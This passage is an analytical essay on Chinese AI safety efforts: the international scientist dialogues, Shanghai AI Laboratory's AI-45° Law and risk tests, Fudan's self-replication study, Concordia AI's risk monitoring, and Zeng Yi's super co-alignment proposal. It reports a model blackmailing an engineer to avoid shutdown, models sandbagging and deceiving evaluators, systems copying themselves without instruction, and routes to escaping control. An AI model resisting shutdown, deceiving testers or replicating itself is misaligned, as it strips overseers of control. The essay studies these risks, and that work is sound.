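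By August 2026 there was more evidence to discuss, though it came from individual countries. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Tsinghua's Dong Ting (2026) cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that describes 19 unauthorised actions by agents during controlled hacking tests. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the tests caused no known harm. Dong is right that such findings are worth more than a company's assurances. But the British institute can report only on the models it tests, and a foreign government would have to accept its results on trust.

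### Yao's warning and the Shanghai statement

In June 2025, Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people, and gave the example of a model that had threatened a manager to avoid being shut down. He appears to have meant a test that Anthropic had published the month before. Anthropic gave a model a job at a fictional firm and let it read emails showing that the firm was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair.

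The blackmail example improves on Yao's speech of July 2024 because it explains why a machine would harm anyone, which his comparison of AI to a more powerful species didn't. Like the complaint-closing program, such a model can't do its job once it is switched off, and a sufficiently capable one will identify threats and lies as ways to prevent a shutdown.

The test shows that the model's safety training had not ruled the behaviour out, but it doesn't show how often models would behave like this in an ordinary office, because researchers designed the situation to leave the model few other options. The result is enough to worry about if companies are going to give such systems access to their email, though it is far from proof of an existential risk. Yao went further in October 2025, when he signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

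The fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, a month after his warning, addressed deception. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, were partners in the event. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes that earlier statements had mostly treated the dangers as future ones. This time the signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

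Much of the rest was familiar. The signatories wanted developers to provide safety assurance by testing systems before release and monitoring them afterwards, and called for research into systems that are safe by design, without relying on safeguards added later. But they changed the red lines, which were now to be "verifiable" and "behavioural", with an international body to coordinate standards. Most of the Beijing red lines had limited systems' abilities. By mid-2025, developers and users wanted many of those abilities, so a rule about actions was probably easier to defend. It also gives up some of the earlier protection, because an inspector who sees no forbidden action can't tell whether a system would never take one or hasn't yet had the chance.

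### London and Singapore

The fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, was mainly about people using AI to carry out attacks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full statement in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with minimal resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had previously had. Some AI systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. Biological misuse was developing more slowly, but AI systems outperformed experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

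These warnings suggest that AI had approached or crossed the third and fourth Beijing lines, depending on what counts as "substantially" or "autonomously". Yet the London statement doesn't mention red lines. It calls for capability thresholds that would trigger testing and, if necessary, delay a model's release, and for governments to put these into a "legal compact" on the grounds that voluntary commitments are not enough. It mentions loss of control only near the end, where it treats the trouble with cyberattacks as a warning of this and other dangers.

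The statement is also more specific than its predecessors. The signatories say developers should give trusted defenders early access to a model, so that they can repair weaknesses before criminals find them. For open-weight models, they recommend removing dangerous biological information from the training data, which they admit would only slow the spread of such knowledge. They want compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, so that suppliers would notice an order for part of a dangerous virus. They also want each leading country to develop its own capacity to test models.

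This agenda is easier for Beijing and Washington to accept. It treats terrorists and criminals as the threat, so neither government has to admit that its own laboratories are the problem, and national testing avoids the question of foreign inspectors. But it postpones the problem of verification that the Venice statement had tried to address. The appeal's figures for what is at stake are presumably not based on any calculation, since they differ between languages. The English version has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

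A month later, many of the same scientists met in Singapore to discuss research. Singapore had hosted the first such exchange in April 2025. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the result, the Singapore Consensus, as the shared priorities of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. The experts divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release.

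*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) added a fourth area, how society can withstand failures that prevention misses. Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhou Bowen and Brian Tse of Concordia AI sat on the 14-member steering committee, and Tse's colleague Oskar Galeev was a lead writer. Contributors included employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

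The document calls behaviour that undermines human control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control. It also notes that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so people may struggle to understand the supervision itself. This is a problem for the first Beijing red line, which relies on explicit human approval. The contributors want research on tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and on ways to check oversight that developers have delegated to AI.

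Casper and Mindermann argue that sharing such research serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost", which helps explain why so many companies could take part. A research agenda also doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything. The contributors acknowledge the limits of research, noting that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them.

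### Whom the scientists speak for

A few eminent scientists who agree in private can't commit anybody else. The Singapore contributors took part "in their individual capacities". Yao and Zeng also signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from NTI, an American group that works on nuclear and biological threats. That statement likewise lists affiliations only to identify people. The organisers also choose whom to invite, and if they want a joint statement, they have little reason to invite people who think the subject is nonsense. Agreement among the participants is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese or Western scientists think in general.

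Companies' participation has also been limited and inconsistent. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements. Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice. Nobody from Zhipu signed in Shanghai, but a co-founder of the start-up StepFun did. The lists include nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

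Still, the statements' language has spread. The UN agency's governance report cites both the Ditchley and the Beijing texts. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, published in February 2026 by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, includes loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction among the risks to prohibit. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk-management framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, strategic deception and several other dangers. This framework is the best evidence of influence, because a laboratory that trains models had made the statements' terms measurable. But scientists from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement, and Tse signed the Shanghai one, so the ideas may have spread mostly among people who already held them.

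Evidence about the government is weaker. Two employees of the research academy under the industry ministry signed the Shanghai statement, so the argument at least reached people who help write Chinese standards. That same week, Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) reports that Chen called AI a strategic priority for the city's development and also spoke of a governance framework. Concordia AI notes that the official summaries don't reveal which safety risks the meeting covered.

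Similar wording in state documents is weak evidence by itself that the dialogues influenced policy. A ministry's expert committee had called for AI to remain under human control two years before the first dialogue. MIRI records that in October 2023, the month of the Ditchley meeting, the foreign ministry supported discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. Neither position can be credited to the scientists at the dialogues. A plan that the World AI Conference issued in July 2025 is closer to the Venice statement because it proposes emergency responses and mutually recognised safety tests, but Concordia AI could not find any government body responsible for carrying it out.

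The dialogues at least continued when official talks between China and the United States stopped. In an article of September 2026, Xiao Qian, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, wrote that the two governments had last held formal talks on AI in May 2024, and that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had agreed two years later to resume them. In between, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice, Shanghai and London and worked out in some detail what an agreement might contain. Diplomats may ignore most of this work, but it gives them much more to start from than they would otherwise have had.

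## Shanghai AI Laboratory and the tests for dangerous capabilities

Red lines are of little use unless someone can test whether a model has crossed them. Shanghai AI Laboratory has taken on much of this testing in China, and Logogram ranks the laboratory's tests for dangerous capabilities among the best in the country. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, previously led AI work at JD.com, a large online retailer. He says he began thinking about AGI in 2016, but he started speaking publicly about safety more recently.

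Zhou gave the closing remarks at a forum that Concordia AI held during the World AI Conference in July 2024. He warned that the risks, including loss of control, would grow as AI approached what he called "SuperAI". His colleague Qiao Yu said at the same forum that researchers still had a limited understanding of the risks of large models, and called for more rigorous ways to test them.

### The AI-45° Law

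Zhou's best-known proposal is the "AI-45° Law". *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that Zhou co-wrote, recommends that AI capability and safety improve at the same rate, with some deviation allowed. (The first author is Chao Yang of the laboratory, not Yang Yaodong.) On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, a developer that improves both equally moves up the diagonal, at 45 degrees. It isn't a law in the scientific sense, since Zhou and colleagues think the field is nowhere near following it.

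Yang and colleagues call current AI "crippled AI" because its capability has grown much faster than its safety. Developers usually build a model first and repair it when somebody finds a fault. Testers who deliberately attack a model find some of its weaknesses but never all of them. People can remove or alter the watermarks that identify AI-generated content, and filters added to a finished model often make it less useful. Yang and colleagues want developers to plan for safety from the start.

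*R²AI* (2025), a later paper that builds on the law, treats short departures from the diagonal as tolerable but warns that a long period below it makes catastrophic misalignment more likely. It also treats too much safety as a fault, because rising above the diagonal "may unnecessarily stall innovation."

The main difficulty is that neither axis has a unit, so the angle has no meaning until someone decides how much safety is equivalent to one unit of capability. Suppose that in one year a model's score in a mathematics exam rises from 60 to 80, and the share of harmful requests it refuses rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The model has moved along the diagonal. If we instead measure capability by the length of task the model can finish, and this grew from one hour to four, then its capability has quadrupled while its refusal rate has risen by a third, and the same model has fallen far below the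 line.

Improving at the same rate is also different from being at the same level. If a model starts with 70 points for capability and 30 for safety and gains ten of each, its safety is still 40 points behind. To get back to the diagonal, its developers would have to improve safety faster than capability for some time, possibly by slowing down their work on capability. Yang and colleagues say that safety is already far behind, but they don't say whether they want it to catch up with capability or only to improve at the same rate.

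Wang Yingchun, who helps run the laboratory's governance research, told the 2024 forum that capabilities and safety measures should advance at a ratio of roughly 1:1, and Zhou called for more balanced investment in the two. Spending would provide a common unit for the ratio, and if developers applied it to their budgets, half of their research money would go to safety. Ji Weidong, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported one-third at the same event. Zhang Ya-Qin suggested 10 per cent, although nine months earlier he had signed the Ditchley statement, which called for at least a third. Equal spending wouldn't guarantee equal progress, because one problem may be much harder than the other.

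The idea may not be entirely Zhou's own. According to Logogram, he introduced it soon after METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a similar graph with dangerous capabilities on one axis and protective measures on the other. METR was then promoting responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that such a policy specifies how capable a model the developer can safely handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until those protections improve.

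The two proposals are superficially similar, but a responsible scaling policy requires a developer to stop under certain conditions, while Zhou's law sets a direction. A developer slightly below Zhou's line can always promise to catch up. Zhou's law also treats being too safe as possible, which METR's approach does not. METR's approach seems more useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, though Zhou's law is easier to remember and has probably done more to make the general point in China.

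Yang and colleagues adopt the Beijing dialogue's five red lines, which a model should not cross, but change their meaning by placing them in the lower right of the graph, where capability is high and safety is low. Under the Beijing statement, no system should be able to carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, however well its developer guards it. On the graph, a system with that ability could be acceptable if its safety were high enough. The yellow line, which marks the approach to the red zone, comes from the early-warning thresholds of the Venice dialogue and resembles the thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy.

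### The Causal Ladder

The same paper proposes a technical route along the diagonal, called the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". It is based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", which ranks questions by how much a person must understand to answer them.

The manager of the complaint-closing program could ask all three kinds of question. On the lowest rung, association, she notices that customers whose complaints close quickly tend to be satisfied. On the second, intervention, she asks whether closing complaints faster would satisfy more people. She can't tell from the pattern, because the quick complaints may be the easy ones. On the third, the counterfactual, she asks whether a particular customer who left would have stayed if somebody had replied.

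Yang and colleagues sort safety techniques into three matching layers. In the first, the Approximate Alignment Layer, a model learns human values from data. This layer includes supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data, such as private information.

The second layer, the Intervenable Layer, allows people or other models to check and change what a system does. It includes RLHF, a version of RLHF in which an AI supplies the feedback, mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight, and adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to withstand them.

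The third, the Reflectable Layer, is for systems that can examine their own decisions. Such a system would review its understanding of human values and plan with a world model, as Yann LeCun had recommended. Counterfactual interpretability would show what the system would have done under different conditions. Yang and colleagues also want several models to check one another's reasoning.

Some of these ideas closely resemble Western ones. Logogram compares the review of values to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model consult written principles, and to Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should remain uncertain about what people want. World models are also central to "guaranteed safe AI", a plan by Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others to prove that a system's actions will stay within set limits. Yang and colleagues cite that plan, but they promise better predictions rather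 than proof.

Logogram objects to where the ladder places several techniques. Machine unlearning is in the first layer and RLHF in the second, yet both often train a model further so that it avoids unwanted behaviour. Yang and colleagues have a partial answer, because in reinforcement learning a model tries something and learns from the result, which is a kind of intervention. But unlearning is also a kind of intervention, since people do it to a finished model. It is also questionable to present counterfactual interpretability as a more advanced form of mechanistic interpretability. Counterfactual interpretability usually refers to ways of explaining older and simpler machine-learning systems, while researchers developed mechanistic interpretability for large neural networks.

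Much of this confusion arises because the layers of the Causal Ladder describe different kinds of things. Pearl's rungs all concern what one reasoner can work out about the world. In the Causal Ladder, the first layer is about what a model learns, the second mostly about what people do to the model, and the third about what the model does to itself, so a technique in the third layer isn't necessarily harder or more reliable than one in the second. A model that reviews its own values may be less trustworthy than one that people can inspect, for the same reason that self-monitoring is a weak defence against a deceptive model.

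Logogram also notes that scalable oversight and mechanistic interpretability are research goals, not finished tools. It is hard to know whether the methods would work on a system as capable as a person. The ladder is therefore more useful as a map of research areas than as a plan.

Yang and colleagues add five levels of trustworthiness, which concern perception, reasoning, decisions, autonomy and collaboration. Each level depends on the ones before it, and the higher levels need more of the techniques from the third layer. In late 2024 they put most large models, including Llama and Qwen, at the perception level. They put OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, at the reasoning level because it checked its reasoning against safety policies.

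This grading method credits a model for having a safety mechanism, whether or not the mechanism works well. If o1 had checked its reasoning and usually reached the wrong conclusion, it would apparently still have qualified. The ladder therefore doesn't provide a unit of measurement for the safety axis either.

### SafeWork-R1 and "make safe AI"

Zhou wants to move from making AI safe, which means repairing a finished system, to making safe AI, which means designing a system to be safe from the start. He has presented the SafeWork line of research as his main effort in this direction. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes its most important product, a reasoning model that handles both images and text.

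The training method, SafeLadder, begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of step-by-step reasoning, followed by several stages of reinforcement learning. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program usually rewards the model for solving a mathematical problem or writing code that runs. SafeLadder uses a set of verifiers that apply different principles, so it rewards the model for safety as well as for correct answers.

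Other techniques work while the model is answering. It can pause to reflect as it searches for information, and a separate "value model" can steer it towards better answers. Users can also correct a false step in its written reasoning and let the model continue from there. This is a practical version of the Intervenable Layer, but it helps only if the written reasoning determines the answer. If it doesn't, the correction would have no effect, or the model would only appear to accept it.

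The researchers report that SafeWork-R1 improved in both safety and general reasoning, and that training it to reason more efficiently also improved its safety. They conclude that safety and capability can grow together. This supports Zhou's law but wasn't an entirely new result, since Safe RLHF had made a small model both more helpful and much less harmful two years earlier. Improvement in both areas also doesn't establish that the model moved at 45 degrees, because that would require measuring safety and capability on a common scale.

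Logogram criticises the method as ordinary. Research on safe-by-design systems generally seeks new architectures that are easier to understand, or mathematical guarantees about behaviour. SafeWork-R1 was trained much like other leading models, with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. Logogram adds that most of the other SafeWork projects are less relevant to severe risks. They deal with checking AI-written code, reducing false statements and using computing power efficiently.

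A conventional method has the advantage that companies could adopt it without rebuilding everything. The criticism is still fair, because the slogan implies more than better training. If a bridge is safe by design, engineers can give reasons to trust it before anyone drives across. The evidence for SafeWork-R1 still comes from testing the finished model, and a model may learn to pass its verifiers' checks without becoming safe.

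*R²AI* suggests that people working on the idea have noticed this difficulty. It first describes "make safe AI" as building systems that are safe by construction, then says the idea needs rethinking. It proposes that safety should be an ability that keeps adapting as intelligence grows, rather than a one-time guarantee. This is more realistic, but it brings "make safe AI" closer to the practice of repair that Zhou wanted to leave behind.

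### How the framework sets yellow and red lines

The laboratory has made more progress with testing. The risk-management framework it published with Concordia AI in July 2025 defines the lines on Zhou's graph more precisely. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report from the same month, applies the framework to real models.

Under the framework, testers ask where people will use a model, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. For example, the danger from a model that can find weaknesses in software depends on whether it is running in a student's chat window or on a hospital's network, and on whether the threat comes from a criminal who gives it instructions or from the model itself.

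A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, such as an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals. A yellow line is a specific scenario that could lead to such an outcome. A model that stays below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer may release it normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should add protections and control who can use the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both until the risk is under control.

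This is a sensible improvement on the graph, where the yellow line marked only a level of capability. But after a test, someone may connect a harmless chatbot to a bank account or remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A green rating therefore applies only to the conditions the testers considered, and it may become outdated even if the model itself hasn't changed.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

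The laboratory tested 18 models from seven developers, and none crossed a red line. Thirteen of the models were open, including eight from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. The other five were proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory stopped adding models on 10 July 2025.

| Risk | Result in 2025 | Tested again for the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | All models green | Yes |
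| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green | Yes |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No |
| Collusion between AI systems | No zone assigned | No |

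The deception result affects how much we can trust the other results, which is also why the Beijing statement needed its fifth red line. One of the deception tests was for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly so that people underestimate it. Since some reasoning models were in the yellow zone for deception, their other ratings deserve more caution than those of the simpler models.

The laboratory defined "uncontrolled AI research and development" as the risk that a model appears to share its developers' objective while secretly pursuing another. Despite the heading, this is not a test of whether a model can speed up AI research, which would bear on recursive self-improvement. The green ratings therefore don't show that these models were bad at AI research.

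Shanghai AI Lab also measured general capability, and its results show the difficulty of placing models on Zhou's horizontal axis. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B can either reason at length or answer directly. Reasoning at length raised its score on a mathematics competition from 33.3 to 76.7, but lowered its score on GAIA, a test of practical tasks that require tools, from 33.9 to 26.1. An overall score can hide this difference, and calculating one requires someone to decide how much weight to give mathematics relative to practical work.

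The most worrying result for Zhou is that newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion. If their capability was growing at the same time, they were moving away from the diagonal, although none had reached a red line.

Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applies harder tests to five of the seven risks. It uses more complex cyberattack scenarios and tests whether newly released models can persuade other models. Testing persuasion on models is cheaper than experimenting on people and raises fewer ethical problems. However, a model may change its stated opinion for reasons that wouldn't move a person, so these results are weak evidence of an ability to persuade voters or customers.

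The update also studies "mis-evolution", in which an agent gets worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. The complaint-closing program might record that closing a complaint without an answer had earned a good score, then consult this note whenever it was busy. Nobody would have retrained it, and it would look identical to the version that passed the safety test. This is a useful addition because a test before release can't catch a habit that an agent acquires afterwards. The laboratory also proposes and tests mitigations, which the framework requires for models in the yellow zone.

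Unfortunately, the five do not include biological and chemical weapons, the area where another round of tests could have taught Shanghai AI Lab the most. In 2025 the lab could not say which zone most models belonged in for this area, and it asked for deeper study. Judging by the warnings from the London dialogue in April 2026, the green ratings for cyberattack now look too optimistic.

### Fudan's claim about self-replication

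Researchers at Fudan University had reached a much more alarming conclusion about self-replication before the laboratory's first report. In December 2024, Pan Xudong and colleagues released the paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested whether an AI system could make a separate, working copy of itself without human help. Systems based on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50 per cent of trials, and those based on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B in 90 per cent. The researchers contrasted these results with the low risk levels that OpenAI and Google had reported for their own, more capable models.

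In March 2025 the group released a larger study of 32 systems, 11 of which could replicate themselves. Some of the 11 used models small enough to run on a personal computer. The group also reported that in some cases a system copied itself without explicit instructions. News sites outside China repeated the first paper's claim about a red line, which was far more striking than the paper's experimental details.

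Shanghai AI Lab's tests covered 18 models, including both from the first study. The lab put only some reasoning models in the yellow zone for self-replication, and neither model from the first study is a reasoning model, so both were in the green zone. The Chinese team that ran the first study, however, thought both had crossed a red line.

Pan and colleagues disagreed with the laboratory largely because the two groups defined the red line differently. For Pan and colleagues, a system crossed it by making a working copy of itself. The laboratory defined it as an unacceptable outcome and tested for unsupervised copies on other machines. The phrase "red line" comes from the Beijing statement, which makes an exception for copying with human approval and help. Researchers who give a system the task of copying itself have arguably approved the copying.

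Critics can also point out that copying software is easy, and that computer worms have spread between machines for decades without any intelligence. The systems in the first study used open-weight models, whereas a proprietary model would first have to obtain its own files. To escape human control, a copy would also need to find computers to run on, pay for them or steal access, and avoid notice for long enough to matter. The 90 per cent success rate in the laboratory does not measure how likely any of this is.

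Still, these objections concern the title more than the finding. The ability to make a copy is one necessary step towards escape, and Pan and colleagues found it in models well behind the best of their time. The cases without explicit instructions matter most, because a system that copies itself only on request is much less worrying than one that does so without being asked. To judge these cases, one would want to know how often they occurred and how strongly the situation encouraged copying. The same question arose about Anthropic's blackmail test.

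### Comparison with Western company frameworks

In the West, companies have written most such frameworks for their own models. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a frontier safety framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes how developers analyse risk in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). They start with a broad kind of catastrophe, work out which specific harms AI might help someone to cause, and trace a path from the model to the harm. The laboratory's analysis of circumstances, threats and abilities does much the same. The laboratory also ran some of its tests on software from the British government's AI Security Institute.

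Company frameworks also differ from one another. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, while xAI and Magic rely more than others on numerical benchmarks. Most frameworks set out when the company will test its models and how it will check that employees follow the policy.

The main difference is who has to act. A company's framework sets out what that company will do, and the company can stop if its model reaches a threshold. Shanghai AI Lab mostly tests other developers' models. It can place a model from OpenAI or Alibaba in the red zone, but it can't suspend the model's release. Its own models would be a better test of its commitment, but none of the 18 models in the 2025 report came from the laboratory, which develops the InternLM series and trained SafeWork-R1.

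Independent testers also have advantages, since they apply the same questions to every developer and have less reason to protect a product launch. Companies' own frameworks also bind them less firmly than one might hope. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 of them and finds commitments so vague that an outsider often can't determine whether a company has kept them. The median score was 18 per cent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have received only 54 per cent. The assessment notes, however, that the field is young and that low scores may be natural.

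Western governments have begun to turn these voluntary documents into obligations. Logogram notes that California's law SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice both require developers to explain which risks they will evaluate and how the results affect their safeguards. The European code also calls for companies to predict when their systems will pass further thresholds. Such predictions would have been useful in the Shanghai framework, since a yellow line gives more warning if someone has estimated how long a model will take to reach the red line.

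Open-weight models are difficult for both approaches because nobody can recall them after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) addresses these models specifically. Concordia AI wrote it with employees of Z.AI, long known as Zhipu. This is closer to the Western arrangement, because a developer that releases powerful open models helped write the rules. In September 2026, Concordia AI had also reported on Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. A staged release gives a company some time to find problems while it can still change its plans.

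### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

In late 2025 Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to track whether the industry is getting safer, which a report that tests 18 models once can't show. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of the first report, covers 15 developers and the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Each model receives a capability score, a safety score and a risk index for each danger.

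The platform thus scores models on both of Zhou's axes, although a point of capability is still not equivalent to a point of safety. In the first report, models that reason at length were far more capable than those that don't but only about as safe, so they would appear almost directly to the right of the other models on Zhou's graph.

Concordia AI reported that over the previous year the highest risk index had risen by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological weapons, 17 per cent for chemical weapons and 50 per cent for loss of control. These figures are based on the highest index that any model has recorded so far, which cannot fall. One reckless developer could raise it even if every other company improved.

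OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. The indices for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons rose early in the year and then fell for models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax. The loss-of-control index rose sharply for xAI's Grok, as did the biological weapons index for Tencent's Hunyuan. Open-weight models were generally about as safe as proprietary ones. But the tests measured models with their safeguards in place, which is less reassuring for open-weight models because users can remove those safeguards.

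Models' dangerous knowledge was growing faster than their tendency to refuse dangerous requests. On a test of whether models could exploit software weaknesses, the best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 within a year. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures. On one set of dangerous biological questions, only 15 per cent of models refused more than four-fifths of the time, and 35 per cent refused less than a fifth of the time. Many models were also easy to trick, and only 40 per cent scored above 80 out of 100 when testers tried 31 known ways of getting round safeguards.

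Loss of control is much harder to measure. The platform relies partly on an honesty test, on which only four models scored above 80 and 30 per cent of models scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities and intentions. This is reasonable, but a high score is less informative than a low one, because a model could be honest in the test and still resist being shut down in a situation that the test didn't cover.

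Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that, by the first quarter of the year, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because methods such as Safe RLHF reduce only the harm that people can recognise and label, and teaching a model to refuse criminals does not by itself teach it to accept correction from its developers.

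The limited improvement did not bring the overall risk down for long. On 12 August 2026, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The new version may include harder tests or calculate its indices differently, so some of the increase could come from changes in measurement rather than in the models. Running the old tests on the new models as well would be the surest way to separate the two.

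## Zeng Yi and the proposal that humans and AI align with each other

On 18 July 2023, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI and international security. In his published text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), Zeng warned of human extinction in both the short and the long term. The long-term danger was that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and he thought that finding such reasons might take decades.

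In the short term, he saw a danger that people had no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses without understanding life or death. He didn't explain how this could cause extinction, but his recommendations suggest he was thinking of war. He wanted people to keep the final decision on nuclear weapons and to keep AI out of negotiations between countries. He also warned against overloading the people who supervise AI-enabled weapons. An officer with two minutes to assess an AI's false report of an attack might well approve a real attack in response, and this could happen with the AI of 2023.

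The official UN summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*, records Zeng's view that existing systems had no real understanding and couldn't be trusted as responsible agents. He also complained that chatbots say "I think" when there is no "I" in them. By 2025, he was proposing to build AI with a self.

### What super co-alignment means

*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), first titled *Redefining Superalignment*, argues that people and AI will have to work out their values together. Most alignment research assumes that people supply the values and AI adopts them, an approach that Zeng and his colleagues think will fail with superintelligence.

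They present this as an alternative to the main Western research question, which is how weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems. OpenAI studied a small version of that question in 2023 by using a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label training examples for GPT-4. GPT-4 recovered much of its own superior ability instead of simply copying the weaker model's mistakes. If that result held for more capable systems, people might be able to train a superintelligence that understands more than they do.

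Zeng and colleagues doubt that weak-to-strong generalization will hold. They argue that a strong model may deceive a weak supervisor who can't detect the deception. They also point out that GPT-4 is not a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence might have no motive to remain a "learner". These are good objections, and many Western researchers share the first. But they also apply to super co-alignment, because someone still has to check whether the AI has acquired the right values, and that person will be weaker than the AI.

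The proposal still includes outside supervision. Automated tools would look for cases where an AI's values differ from people's, explain the cause and suggest corrections, but people would make the final decisions. The safeguards would change as the system grew more capable and as human values changed. Zeng and colleagues describe what these tools should do but don't build any. Explaining a superintelligence's values is a large part of the problem that Western interpretability researchers have yet to solve.

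The more distinctive half of the plan concerns the AI's internal development. The AI would first acquire a sense of self, which includes perceiving its own body, remembering its experiences and recognising the effects of its actions on others. It would then develop theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and affective empathy, the ability to share what they feel. Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition to grow out of these abilities, followed by moral reasoning and spontaneous altruism. They take the sequence from an account of evolution in which mammals' care for their young gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups.

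Zeng and colleagues explain why present methods fall short by drawing on Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty. Wang taught that the mind in itself is without good or evil, that both arise when intentions stir, and that people have an innate capacity to tell them apart. By analogy, an untrained model has neither good nor evil in it, and training on human data puts in both. Developers then use RLHF to try to teach the model which is which, but Zeng and colleagues think that knowing good from evil requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self. They cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" for the last step.

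That step is the weakest. Descartes was showing that a thinker can be certain of its own existence, which doesn't establish that engineers must build a sense of self before a machine can think. The practical case for super co-alignment doesn't need this argument, because an AI that cares about people might behave well in situations its rules don't cover, whether or not it counts as thinking.

Researchers elsewhere have had similar ideas. Gonier and Adduci (2023) argue in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* that machines can't make moral decisions without empathy and that engineers should learn from how the brain produces it. At a conference in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton recommended giving AI "maternal instincts" (TMTPost, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). Hinton compares the AI to a mother, while Zeng and colleagues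 want people to raise it like a child, instilling empathy while they can still control it. Their analogy gives people more influence over the AI than Hinton's does, but only for a while.

The last part of the plan is to revise values. Zeng and colleagues see "no reasonable logic" by which a superintelligence should or would keep to conventional human values. They expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. People would have to respect its privacy and adapt their laws, while the AI would have to be altruistic, ensure safety and accept constraints. Both would commit to trusting each other and respecting different kinds of intelligence. Present systems can't take part, because only AGI-level AI could help design the values. The list of principles is a first draft, which later generations of people and machines would revise.

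### Breaking the vat to save the child

The co-alignment paper contains no experiments. It cites two studies by members of the same group, both set in very small artificial worlds, as evidence that empathy can produce moral behaviour.

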